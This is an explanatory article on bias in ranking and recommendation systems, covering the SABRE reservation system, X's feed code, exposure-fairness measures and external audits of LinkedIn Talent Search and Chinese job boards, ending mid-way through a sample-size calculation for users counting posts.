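# Algorithmic bias in ranking and recommendation, and how users can detect and report it

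## What do ranking and recommendation systems do, and when is one biased?

A ranking system is software that scores items and shows them in order. Search engines, social feeds, shopping sites and job boards all use one. A recommender system is a ranking system that picks items for a person who hasn't searched for anything, as a social feed does. The order matters because people tend to look at and choose items near the top regardless of their quality, a tendency researchers call position bias. Algorithmic bias, by contrast, is a systematic and unjustified advantage or disadvantage that a system gives to some people, sources or viewpoints.

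The problem is older than the web. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines. Staff at American learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when a better one was listed below it. A group inside the company chose sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice employees called "screen science". Agents and competitors noticed that the first result was often an American flight much longer and more expensive than the alternatives (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*). Antitrust investigations followed. The company's president told Congress that American had built the system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to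 disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

SABRE hurt both travellers, who paid for worse flights, and rival airlines, which lost sales. Every ranking system likewise has readers, who look at the list, and providers, the people or businesses whose posts, profiles or products it ranks. Both groups are end users, since neither built the system, and a bias can hurt one without the other noticing.

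### One refresh of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version component by component. X released a rewritten system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the description it publishes with the newer code follows the same broad sequence as the 2025 version (X, 2026).

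When someone opens the feed, the system first collects candidates, because it cannot score every post on the platform. X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700, some from accounts the reader follows and the rest from about 35 sources that search elsewhere on X. Search engines work similarly. A fast method fetches pages that match the words of the query, and a slower model then reorders them. Providers carry most of the risk at this stage, since a post that misses the shortlist cannot appear. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that when the first stage gives some groups too little exposure (the share of attention an item can expect from its place in the ranking), reordering the shortlist is unlikely to correct this completely.

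Filters then remove duplicates, posts the reader has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. The 2025 code also has four filters that can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, labels as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The release doesn't define spam. These filters are off by default in the published code, but if X has turned them on, a provider whose post is mislabeled loses readers and has no written rule to contest.

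Next comes prediction. A search engine estimates how relevant a page is to the query. A feed has no query, so X's model estimates how likely the reader is to do each of 15 things with a post, such as like it, reply to it, or block its author. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After the first code release in 2023, the researcher Solomon Messing reported weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking post B and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, A scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127 and B scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. B ranks higher, although the reader is five times as likely to like A. This harms readers if what they react to differs from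 what they want to see, and it harms providers whose work people appreciate but don't reply to. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights are zero because X sets the real ones elsewhere.

The system then adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. By default, the 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an account the reader does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score. Sorting turns small gaps in score into large gaps in attention, which again disadvantages the provider.

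Personalisation, which means fitting the ranking to one person's data, happens both when the system picks candidates and when it predicts reactions. X says its rewritten model has no hand-built features and infers relevance from what each person liked, replied to and shared. Leaving gender or race out of the inputs does not keep them from affecting the result, because a history of likes can serve as a proxy, a signal that stands in for another. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, describe an experiment in which a recommender built on a language model suggested cheaper restaurants when names with ties to the Black community appeared.

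Finally, the reader's clicks become training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the system decides what people see and their reactions train the next version, so small distortions compound. A post near the bottom gets few clicks because few people saw it, but in the log it then looks dull. Its provider loses an audience, and readers get a narrower choice with each cycle.

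### When a difference counts as bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard account of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This excludes random glitches, which aren't systematic, and consistent differences with a good reason, which aren't unfair. They classify biases by origin.

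Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the aims of the people who commission and design the system, and exists before any code is written. An image search that learns from a web full of pictures of male executives picks up this kind of bias. SABRE's deliberate bias was also of this kind.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the tool, such as the fact that a list has to put something first. If two job applicants score 0.81 and 0.80, a fixed sort always puts the same one on top, and that applicant gets more attention because of position bias, even though the difference in scores may be noise. Some researchers therefore propose randomly varying the order of items with nearly equal relevance.

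Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. In 2012 YouTube let uploaders mark a video as a "response" to another, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend it next. A group of uploaders marked videos with cleavage in the thumbnail as responses to popular clips on topical subjects, often news and politics, and won a large audience. Sandvig and colleagues point out that nobody broke the law and that YouTube's engineers meant no harm. Nobody measured how much the tactic distorted recommendations overall.

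A statistical skew, an unfair disadvantage and a harm are different things, and a job board can produce each without the others. Suppose a hospital is hiring a midwife, and the board lists every licensed applicant by distance from the ward. Nearly all are women because nearly all licensed midwives are. The list is skewed, but the board has treated nobody unfairly and harmed nobody, so a skew is a reason to look for bias but not proof of it. Suppose instead that the board ranks people lower if they took a year off to care for a parent, and that this affects equal numbers of men and women. That is unfair to them, but a count by sex would show no skew, and if the hospital reads every application anyway, nobody loses an interview. Finally, if a swindler posts a fake vacancy and the board lists it by date like any other, applicants of every sort may lose money, which is a harm without a skew or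 an unfair ranking. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that some algorithmic harms are not best understood as biases, and that some biases do no harm.

### The main kinds of bias in rankings

Unequal exposure is the most general kind of bias. The system ranks members of one group, or their work, below equally good competitors, so they get less attention. Rezk and colleagues describe a direct test by Wilson and Caliskan for software that ranks CVs, which changes only the names on identical CVs to suggest a different ethnicity or gender and checks whether the ranking changes. Unequal exposure can also affect readers, as when a system shows advertisements for highly paid jobs to women less often than to men. Bias against providers is harder to study because researchers rarely know providers' protected traits. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender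 Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason such studies are scarce and warns that their scarcity doesn't mean the problem is minor.

Stereotyped representation is bias in how results portray a group. The scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" and got mainly pornography. In 2015, according to The Express Tribune's *First woman to appear when you search ‘CEO’ in Google Images*, a University of Washington team found that top image results for female construction workers included models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. If the results were judged only by how many women they showed, those pictures would count as a success. Such results can demean people who are neither readers nor providers.

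*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines popularity bias as a tendency to recommend already well-known items disproportionately. This bias shuts out newcomers, reinforces the under-representation of female musicians, and serves people with unusual tastes badly. Popular items are often popular for a reason, so recommending them isn't always biased, as when a system shows a chart-topper to someone who likes chart-toppers.

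People argue most about viewpoint bias, and there is good evidence of it on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some of them would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 3.1% more likely, while posts from news organisations appeared 58.1% less often. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but not in party allegiance. Moving the other way had no measurable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after switching.

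Whether that skew is a bias depends on what one thinks the feed should have shown its readers, but the feed affected their opinions either way. The algorithmic feed also favoured posts with far more likes and comments, so the skew may be a by-product of optimising for engagement. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one, because it shows more from people who post more often.

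The last kind of bias is a platform favouring its own products, as SABRE did. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google always put its own Google Health first for health-related keywords. Google stopped after the practice drew publicity. Users may have been just as happy with Google's page as with the Mayo Clinic's, so the damage fell on competitors, and Sandvig and colleagues doubt that users would ever have noticed it. In a related case, X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the blue badge, which X sells by subscription, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 version no longer applies these boosts. The ranking model still receives the badge as an input, but outsiders cannot see what effect it has.

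### How many of the pictured CEOs should be women?

Calling any of these patterns unfair requires a definition of fairness, but there is no universal one, as Rampisela (2025) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. Some definitions require equally good results for readers, and others require fair exposure for providers. Either kind can apply to whole groups or to similar individuals.

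Image search shows how much the standards differ. According to *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015), women made up 11% of the top 100 Google images for "CEO" in 2015, but 27% of American CEOs. Under the simplest standard, results should match the population, so 27 of those 100 images should have shown women. The CEO results failed that test, as did those for "author" (25% women, against 56% of actual authors), while those for "nurse" (86% women) came close to the actual share. Even the simplest standard requires choosing a baseline, and an American one may not suit a worldwide search. Results can also include the right share of women but place them too low. Pew Research Center (2018) examined 105 occupations and found that women appeared lower in the results than men.

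A second standard is merit, which requires treating similar items similarly, even if one group then appears more often than another. In an image search for "CEO", merit would mean how well a picture shows a CEO. If most good photographs of CEOs on the web show men, ranking by merit will show mostly men. But estimates of merit come from people. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) reports that people judging image quality have no general preference for men or women but prefer the gender that fits the stereotype of the job. A system that learns merit from their choices will also learn the stereotype.

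The third view is that results should help correct past injustice. If barriers kept women out of top jobs, the 27% figure reflects those barriers, and repeating it in results helps keep them in place. One possible target is equal numbers of women and men. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) measures image results against both equal representation and labour statistics. The choice of standard can change the verdict: results for nurses that show 86% women would count as unbiased against the labour statistics but biased against parity, which they miss by 36 points. Supporters of correction can cite the 2015 research, in which skewed image results shifted viewers' estimates of an occupation's gender balance by about 7%, at least in the short term. The objections are that someone who uses the results to learn what the profession looks like would be misinformed, and that the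 platform would be deciding which injustices to correct.

Much of this dispute is about what an image search is for. If it is meant to show the world as it is, its results should match the population, but if it is meant to supply illustrations for textbooks and slides, there is a better case for showing men and women equally often. On either view, 11% was too low, and ranking by merit would justify it only if the pool of good photographs was just as skewed. The pattern continued after 2015. Stanford University (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 350,000 Google images that found skewed associations between gender and particular occupations.

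### Algorithm audits

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. It is based on tests for discrimination in housing and hiring. In hiring, for example, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to online platforms in 2014 and described five audit designs.

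In a code audit, researchers read the program. Sandvig and colleagues expected code audits to reveal little, because discrimination is not spelled out in any line of code and a system's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its instructions. X's code release supports their view, since Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code relies on something X did not publish, including the ranking model itself. Code audits are also rare. Of the 176 audit studies in a 2025 review, only one inspected source code.

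In a user survey, which Sandvig and colleagues (2014) call a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them or have them share their searches and results. This doesn't interfere with the platform, but memories are unreliable, and if one group reports worse results, the survey cannot establish why. In a scraping audit, researchers send a platform many automated requests and record the responses, which works well for public pages. Sandvig and colleagues feared that scraping might break American computer-misuse law. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) separately lists a similar method, in which researchers collect data through a programming interface (API) that the platform provides.

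Fake-account audits, or sock puppet audits, are most like the CV experiments. Researchers create accounts that differ in one trait and compare what each receives, so they can attribute a difference to that trait. These audits involve deception, put false data on the platform and carry the same legal risk. A crowdsourced audit replaces the fake accounts with real people, either paid or volunteers, who run searches chosen by the researchers. Sandvig and colleagues considered this design the most promising, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which used paid participants and a browser extension, is similar to it.

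In all of these designs, a researcher decides beforehand what to look for. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for testing that users do themselves during ordinary use, when something looks wrong to them.

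## How is bias in a ranking measured?

An audit needs a number to compare with its standard, and for rankings that number is often exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, calculate it from position alone. Each rank j gets a weight that stands for how much attention people pay to it:

weight(j) = 1 / log₂(j + 1)

The first result has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29. A group's exposure is the average weight of its items:

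Exposure(G) = (sum of the weights of G's items) / (number of items in G)

Suppose a search returns ten results, with group A at ranks 1 to 5 and group B at ranks 6 to 10. A's weights are 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which average 0.59. B's are 0.36, 0.33, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.29, which average 0.32. A therefore gets about 1.85 times B's exposure. This calculation doesn't use relevance scores, so the ratio is the same whether A's results are far better than B's or only slightly better.

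Singh and Joachims give the example of six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The groups differ by only 0.03 in average relevance, but under the formula the women get 45% less exposure than the men. (The paper says 30%, which is close to the absolute difference, 0.71 minus 0.39.)

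The weights are a convention borrowed from older measures of search quality. A platform can measure its position bias by moving results around and recording what people look at or click, but an outsider usually has to assume how attention falls with rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) also cites evidence that visually prominent results draw more attention than their rank predicts, so a highlighted listing in fourth place may get more exposure than the formula assigns it.

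### Parity and proportionality

Demographic parity of exposure requires both groups to get the same average exposure:

Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)

The main alternative is exposure in proportion to relevance, where Relevance(G) is the average relevance score of the group's items:

Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B)

A ranking can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that in the ten-result example A's results have an average relevance of 0.74 and B's 0.40, so A's are 1.85 times as relevant. With A at ranks 1 to 5, A also gets 1.85 times the exposure, so the ranking passes the proportionality test and fails parity. If A's results are instead at ranks 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and B's at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, their average exposures become 0.456 and 0.453. The ranking then passes parity to within 1% but fails proportionality, because A's results are 1.85 times as relevant and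 get about the same exposure.

Parity ignores relevance. This hardly matters for the six job applicants, since enforcing parity lowers a standard measure of the list's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. But Singh and Joachims point out that parity would require the same mixture of men and women even if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and then roughly every second person on the list would be unsuitable.

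Sometimes no ranking can achieve proportionality. With five results in each group, even the most lopsided order gives one group only 1.85 times the other's exposure. If A's results are three times as relevant as B's, every possible order of these ten results fails the test, so an auditor would be reporting a failure that the platform can't fix by reordering them. Both tests also compare averages, so they don't detect unfairness within a group. For example, the top man among the six applicants gets twice the exposure of the third man, who is almost as relevant.

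A single order rarely satisfies either formula exactly. Singh and Joachims therefore let the system choose at random among several orders, with probabilities that make exposure fair on average. They suggest keeping each person's order the same when they repeat a search, because a changing list is awkward to use. One person could therefore keep seeing the same lopsided list even though the system is fair across all its users.

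### Relevance scores learned from clicks

The proportionality test is only as good as its relevance scores, and systems often learn those from clicks. Singh and Joachims use a simple model of a click:

P(click) = P(the person looks at the item) × P(the item is relevant)

Suppose all ten results in the example are equally good, and half of the people who look at a result click it. With A on top, the click rates average 0.29 for A and 0.16 for B because more people look at the top. A system that treats click rates as relevance will score A's results as 1.85 times as relevant. That equals the ratio of their exposures, so the ranking passes the proportionality test. It would also pass if B were on top, since the clicks would then favour B. The test cannot detect the bias because the relevance scores are based on clicks that already reflect it.

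If a platform knows how likely people are to look at each position, it can partly correct for position bias by giving more weight to clicks on items that few people saw. Singh and Joachims cite learning methods that do this. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), LinkedIn's engineers tested their fairness software on simulated candidates, partly because position bias makes real logs hard to use for testing.

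Correcting for position does not remove the effect of prejudice among the people who click. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers running the search would find the applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that the women's 0.03 deficit might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. An accurate model would learn that deficit, and sorting by score would then give the women 45% less exposure to all employers. An auditor who suspects this needs evidence of quality from outside the click log, such as the qualifications on a CV.

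### Popularity lift

Exposure formulas need groups, and popularity bias concerns a continuous quantity, so researchers measure it differently. One measure is popularity lift, from *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020). It compares what a system recommends with what the person chose before:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the person's history) / average popularity of items in the person's history

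An item's popularity here is the number of times people have watched, bought or rated it. If the films in someone's history average 2,000 viewers and the recommended films average 3,000, the lift is 0.5. A lift of zero means the recommendations are as popular on average as what the person usually picks, even if the person usually picks hits, and a negative lift means they are more obscure.

Popularity lift can miss a mismatch between recommendations and a person's tastes because it uses only averages. Someone who alternates between blockbusters and obscure films may get a list of moderately successful films, with a lift of zero and nothing they like. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* criticises the measure for this reason. A person's history is also an imperfect benchmark, since earlier recommendations helped shape it.

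For providers, a more natural measure is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if the system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the recommendations. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that the Gini index and the average popularity of recommended items are the two most common measures. Neither depends on who receives which item. If a music service swapped the lists of a pop fan and a free-jazz fan, both listeners would get worse recommendations, but neither measure would change. For this reason, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues for measuring the effect on users as well as on items.

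Ratings can be concentrated on a few items before any algorithm runs. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings. High ratings are also concentrated on the popular films, which can further bias a model towards them.

### Items that never reach the list

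The exposure calculations so far cover only items that appear in the ranking. An item that the system drops when it collects candidates has zero exposure, but a measure that averages over the visible list leaves it out.

Who gets shortlisted can matter more than the order of the shortlist. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are qualified for a job, and the first stage shortlists 40 of the men and 10 of the women. The second stage then orders the shortlist so that the average man and the average woman on it get equal exposure. An auditor who sees only the shortlist will find parity, but across all 100 qualified people, the average man gets four times the exposure of the average woman. In the ten-result example, the most biased order possible produced a ratio of only 1.85.

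Mansoury and colleagues note that software which reorders a list to make it fairer works better when it starts from a longer list of candidates, but that longer lists take more computing.

### An audit of LinkedIn Talent Search

Recruiters use LinkedIn Talent Search to find people to hire, so the candidates are the providers. LinkedIn's 2019 paper described a method for balancing the results by gender. Each gender's target is its share of the retrieved candidates. At each position, the system picks the highest-scoring person from whichever group is furthest below its target, so any stretch starting at the top of the list should contain close to the target share of each.

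In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested LinkedIn's search results from outside, without the company's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were for general job titles such as "civil engineer". The other 38 were narrower, based on job advertisements and designed to return fewer than 1,000 people so that the researchers could see the whole list. They repeated most searches over five consecutive days.

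LinkedIn doesn't show candidates' gender or race, so the researchers inferred both from names. For gender, they looked up each first name in US Social Security records and assigned the sex more common for that name, then used two commercial services for names that weren't in the records. This left 2.3% of candidates unlabelled. Two of the researchers labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

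Race was much harder to identify. Software that guesses race from first and last names matched the human labels 65.5% of the time across four categories, and the two human labellers agreed with each other on 82% of profiles. The researchers then reduced the categories to "non-Hispanic white" and "other", which raised the software's match rate to 72%.

Gender balance in a ranking can be measured with skew, a statistic from a LinkedIn paper. Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top k results divided by its share of all the candidates retrieved. If 40% of the retrieved candidates are women but only 30 of the top 100 are, women's skew is ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group. LinkedIn reported in 2019 that its method had improved average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worst-off group's share of the top 100 was, on average,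 about 99% of its share of the retrieved candidates.

Behzad and colleagues found an average of −0.360 in the top 25 results (the first page), which corresponds to about 70% of the expected share. The average in the top 100 was −0.213, or about 81% of the expected share. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women were consistently the worse-off group.

Those figures fall well short of LinkedIn's, but they overstate the bias. A shuffled list would fall short too, because a small sample seldom matches its target exactly and the logarithm penalises a shortfall more than it rewards an equal surplus. The researchers ran this check, and the gap between the sexes is more informative:

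| Difference between men's and women's average skew | Top 25 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| General job titles | 0.265 | 0.058 |
| Narrow searches | 0.184 | 0.092 |
| Shuffled lists | 0.041 | 0.035 |

On the first page, the difference is four to six times what random shuffling produces, but by the hundredth result it is much closer to chance. Behzad and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that LinkedIn still balances its results by gender in some way. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, however. Several of the narrow searches returned fewer than 200 people, and a count that includes nearly everyone retrieved must have nearly the same gender shares as the whole group.

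Women in the top 25 on the first day were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to be missing on a later day, and in the top 50 the difference was about 4 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing women had found jobs or the system had reshuffled them. They found no consistent pattern for race, but the race labels were so unreliable that this is weak evidence of fairness.

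The audit shows that the first page departs from LinkedIn's published target. The researchers had no measure of qualification, so they couldn't tell whether LinkedIn ranks women below equally qualified men. LinkedIn's score also includes an estimate of how likely a person is to answer a recruiter, which may differ between men and women for reasons unrelated to skill. Profiles identical except for gender would have helped separate these explanations, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered the researchers' attempts to create them.

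Comparing a ranking with the retrieved candidates can also miss bias in the retrieval stage, which selects those candidates. When Behzad and colleagues compared the general searches with national workforce statistics instead, the differences were markedly larger. Retrieval might be dropping women in some occupations, but fewer women in those occupations might have LinkedIn profiles, or New York might differ from the country as a whole. The researchers used a cheap version of the recruiting tool that shows only people within three connections of the account holder, so they could reach perhaps 4.5 million members. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts, who could presumably see more.

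### Identical men and women on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, held qualifications constant by using fictitious job seekers. They created 2,240 profiles on China's four largest job boards, in pairs with the same education, experience, current job and city, both looking for the same kind of work. The profiles in each pair differed only in declared gender and in having a male or female name. The job seekers here are the readers of the ranking, and the study examines which vacancies the boards show them.

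The researchers made both profiles in a pair public at the same time and recorded the jobs shown to each before either was used to click on anything. They then used each profile to apply to its top ten recommendations in three rounds, two weeks apart. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the boards made 177,320 recommendations to these profiles.

Within a pair, 87.6% of the recommended jobs were the same. The remaining 12.4% doesn't measure bias, because job boards deliberately spread good vacancies among applicants, and two identical men might also get slightly different lists. A better test is whether the unshared jobs differ in a consistent direction, and they did. Jobs shown only to men paid 1.5% more and asked for 7% more experience than jobs shown only to women. Across all recommendations, including the shared ones, the average gaps were 0.2% in pay and 0.9% in experience.

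The wording of the advertisements differed more. Zhang and Kuhn scored how stereotypically male or female 172 common words and phrases were, using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Advertisements shown only to women more often mentioned patience, carefulness, or the applicant's face and figure, while those shown only to men more often mentioned leadership and night work. The gap in stereotypically female wording was 0.58 standard deviations among jobs shown to only one gender and 0.07 among all recommendations.

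Most of this must have come from the boards' use of gender or name, the only two things that differed between the profiles. The gaps in wording, experience and employer size were already in the first lists, before the boards could learn from the profiles' behaviour or recruiters' reactions. Zhang and Kuhn think the boards used the declared gender, which Chinese boards may legally do. The pay gap was not statistically significant in that first round alone.

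The gap in stereotypically female wording, averaged over shared and unshared jobs, rose from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10 in six weeks, as the profiles kept applying for the jobs the boards ranked highest. Real applicants are choosier, so for them the gap might grow faster or not at all.

The gaps are small partly because each profile named a narrow industry and occupation, which left the boards little room to steer women from, say, engineering into administration. A job seeker with vaguer plans might see larger differences. The data are also more than five years old, and the boards may have changed their algorithms since.

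People could disagree about how much of this is unfair. Jobs shown only to women were more likely to offer flexible hours, which many women want. The boards were guessing preferences from gender, which saves time for women with typical preferences but hides suitable jobs from others. Zhang and Kuhn suggest the boards could ask people what they want instead.

### Rankings, labels and benchmarks

Both audits needed far more rankings than one person would see in ordinary use, because a single list is too coarse to measure bias. Women can make up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the top three results, so even a perfectly balanced system would miss a 40% target there. Averaging over many searches and days separates consistent bias from this noise, and is the only way to judge a system that varies its order on purpose.

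They also needed to know which group each item or person belonged to. Wrong labels usually make bias look smaller, because they mix the groups together. If two groups are the same size and labels are wrong at random, 95% accurate labels preserve 90% of the true gap between the groups, while 72% accurate labels preserve only 44%. If agreement with human labellers is a fair guide to accuracy, the LinkedIn audit could have missed more than half of any racial gap. Errors that aren't random, such as a tool misreading the names of one ethnic group more than others, can also make a gap appear where none exists. LinkedIn's own data is little better, since only about 6% of its American members have told it their race.

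Every measure compares the ranking with a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark affects both the size of the gap and whether the measure works. If no women appear in the top k, their skew is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Rampisela warns that researchers have proposed many fairness measures for recommender systems without checking for such cases or working out which lists would get the best and worst scores. As a benchmark, Behzad and colleagues had to choose between the retrieved candidates, who may already reflect a biased first stage, and national statistics, which may not fit New York. Zhang and Kuhn could compare each male profile with an otherwise identical female one, but that requires a platform where researchers can create profiles.

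## Why can a single user rarely see the bias?

Behzad and colleagues needed 78 searches to find a gap on LinkedIn. An ordinary user has one account, sees one list at a time and rarely knows what that list would look like for anyone else.

### What readers miss

Users of a personalised feed see only their own version, so they can rarely make the comparison that would reveal a bias. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 test accounts on X in November 2024. A language model chose what each account liked and followed to match a fixed political persona. For left-leaning accounts, toxic posts were 80% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For right-leaning accounts, there was no significant difference. A left-leaning user and a right-leaning user could therefore disagree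 about whether X promotes toxic posts while both describing their own feeds accurately.

People who have been harmed face the same problem. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) reports that Facebook's delivery system skewed scam ads towards Hispanic participants, although the advertisers had not narrowed the audience. A participant who saw these ads had no way of knowing that other people saw fewer of them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out that the accepted notions of fairness apply to groups, even though individuals bear the harm.

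Users have even less to go on when a feed omits items. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. They compared 50,000 members whose newsfeeds left out posts that software had scored as offensive with 50,000 whose feeds left out nothing. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but members visited, read and posted as much as before. In an earlier trial, Nextdoor added a switch to each filtered thread that restored the hidden comments, and members used it less than 1% of the times it appeared. The trials didn't measure whether anyone noticed the missing content. Fewer than one in a thousand of the posts members viewed were offensive, so people might well notice the loss of something they cared about.

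A reader can find some omissions by comparing her feed with the list of accounts she follows, or by using a chronological feed if the platform lets her keep it, but neither check covers accounts she has never heard of. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) applied the first check systematically to Facebook and found only a fraction of the followed publishers in the top position. On chronological feeds, Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a*…, reports that an Amsterdam court found Meta had breached the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to preserve users' choice of one.

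Bias often harms people who never see the result. The campaign group Global Witness placed real British job ads on Facebook without targeting them by gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses. The mechanic ad did no harm to the men who saw it, while a woman who would have applied but was never shown it had no ad to report.

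### Providers see their reach but not its cause

TikTok tells creators how many views a video got, but not why. Many suspect shadowbanning, in which a platform shows an account or post less widely without telling its owner. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) tested this suspicion by recording the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026.

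When Ibrahim and Girmay compared whole accounts, they found no significant difference in reach between pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli ones. The pro-Palestinian accounts did get fewer views per follower, but they were 3.6 times as large at the median, and views don't rise in proportion to followers, so dividing by followers makes large accounts look worse. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and their videos were typically less than an hour old when the recording began. The pro-Israeli videos were typically 128 hours old, so they had had more time to collect views. A creator with a disappointing video can't tell whether the cause was a factor like these, suppression, or people seeing the video and scrolling past. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, only the platform's own logs could separate these explanations.

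### Proxies, experiments and slow losses

A user who suspects that a system uses gender may find no setting or label that mentions it. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber job ads and 85% female for supermarket cashier ads. The researchers also ran ads with stereotypically male or female pictures made more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered these ads to different audiences, evidently because its software read the image data and predicted who would respond.

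An advertiser's budget can also skew who sees an ad. Identical ads aimed at the same people reached audiences that were over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, which is consistent with advertisers competing harder for women. So even a user who correctly spots a skew can't tell whether it comes from recorded gender, a proxy or an auction. Those tests date from 2019, but Global Witness found strong skews in several countries in 2022 and 2023, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. In the Dutch case that followed, Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm.

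Systems also change while people are trying to understand them. Nextdoor introduced its first comment filter in five waves between August and October 2022 and assigned members to it at random, so two neighbours who opened the same thread that September could have seen different comments by chance. X replaced its ranking system in January 2026, so a provider who compares her reach in December 2025 and February 2026 is comparing results from two different systems.

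Small disadvantages can also grow too slowly to notice. The wording gap on the Chinese job boards was still small after it had more than doubled. Suppose two equally good providers start with the same size audience, and one loses 2% of hers each month relative to the other. After three years, her audience is 48% the size of her competitor's (0.98³⁶ = 0.48). If her views normally swing by 20% from month to month, no single month will look suspicious.

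### How many posts would a user have to count?

Suppose a user thinks women should write 50% of the posts in her feed, and the system's true share is 45%. She counts 100 posts and finds 45 by women. She can conclude very little from this, because a fair feed would show 45 or fewer nearly one time in five.

A significance test sets a limit on such false alarms. With a 5% test, she declares a bias only if her count is so far from 50% that a fair feed would produce a result that extreme at most 5% of the time. The test is two-sided if she would also count a surplus of women as a bias. Power is the chance that the test detects a real gap of a given size, so with 80% power she would still miss this one a fifth of the time. The number of posts she needs is roughly

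n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 780

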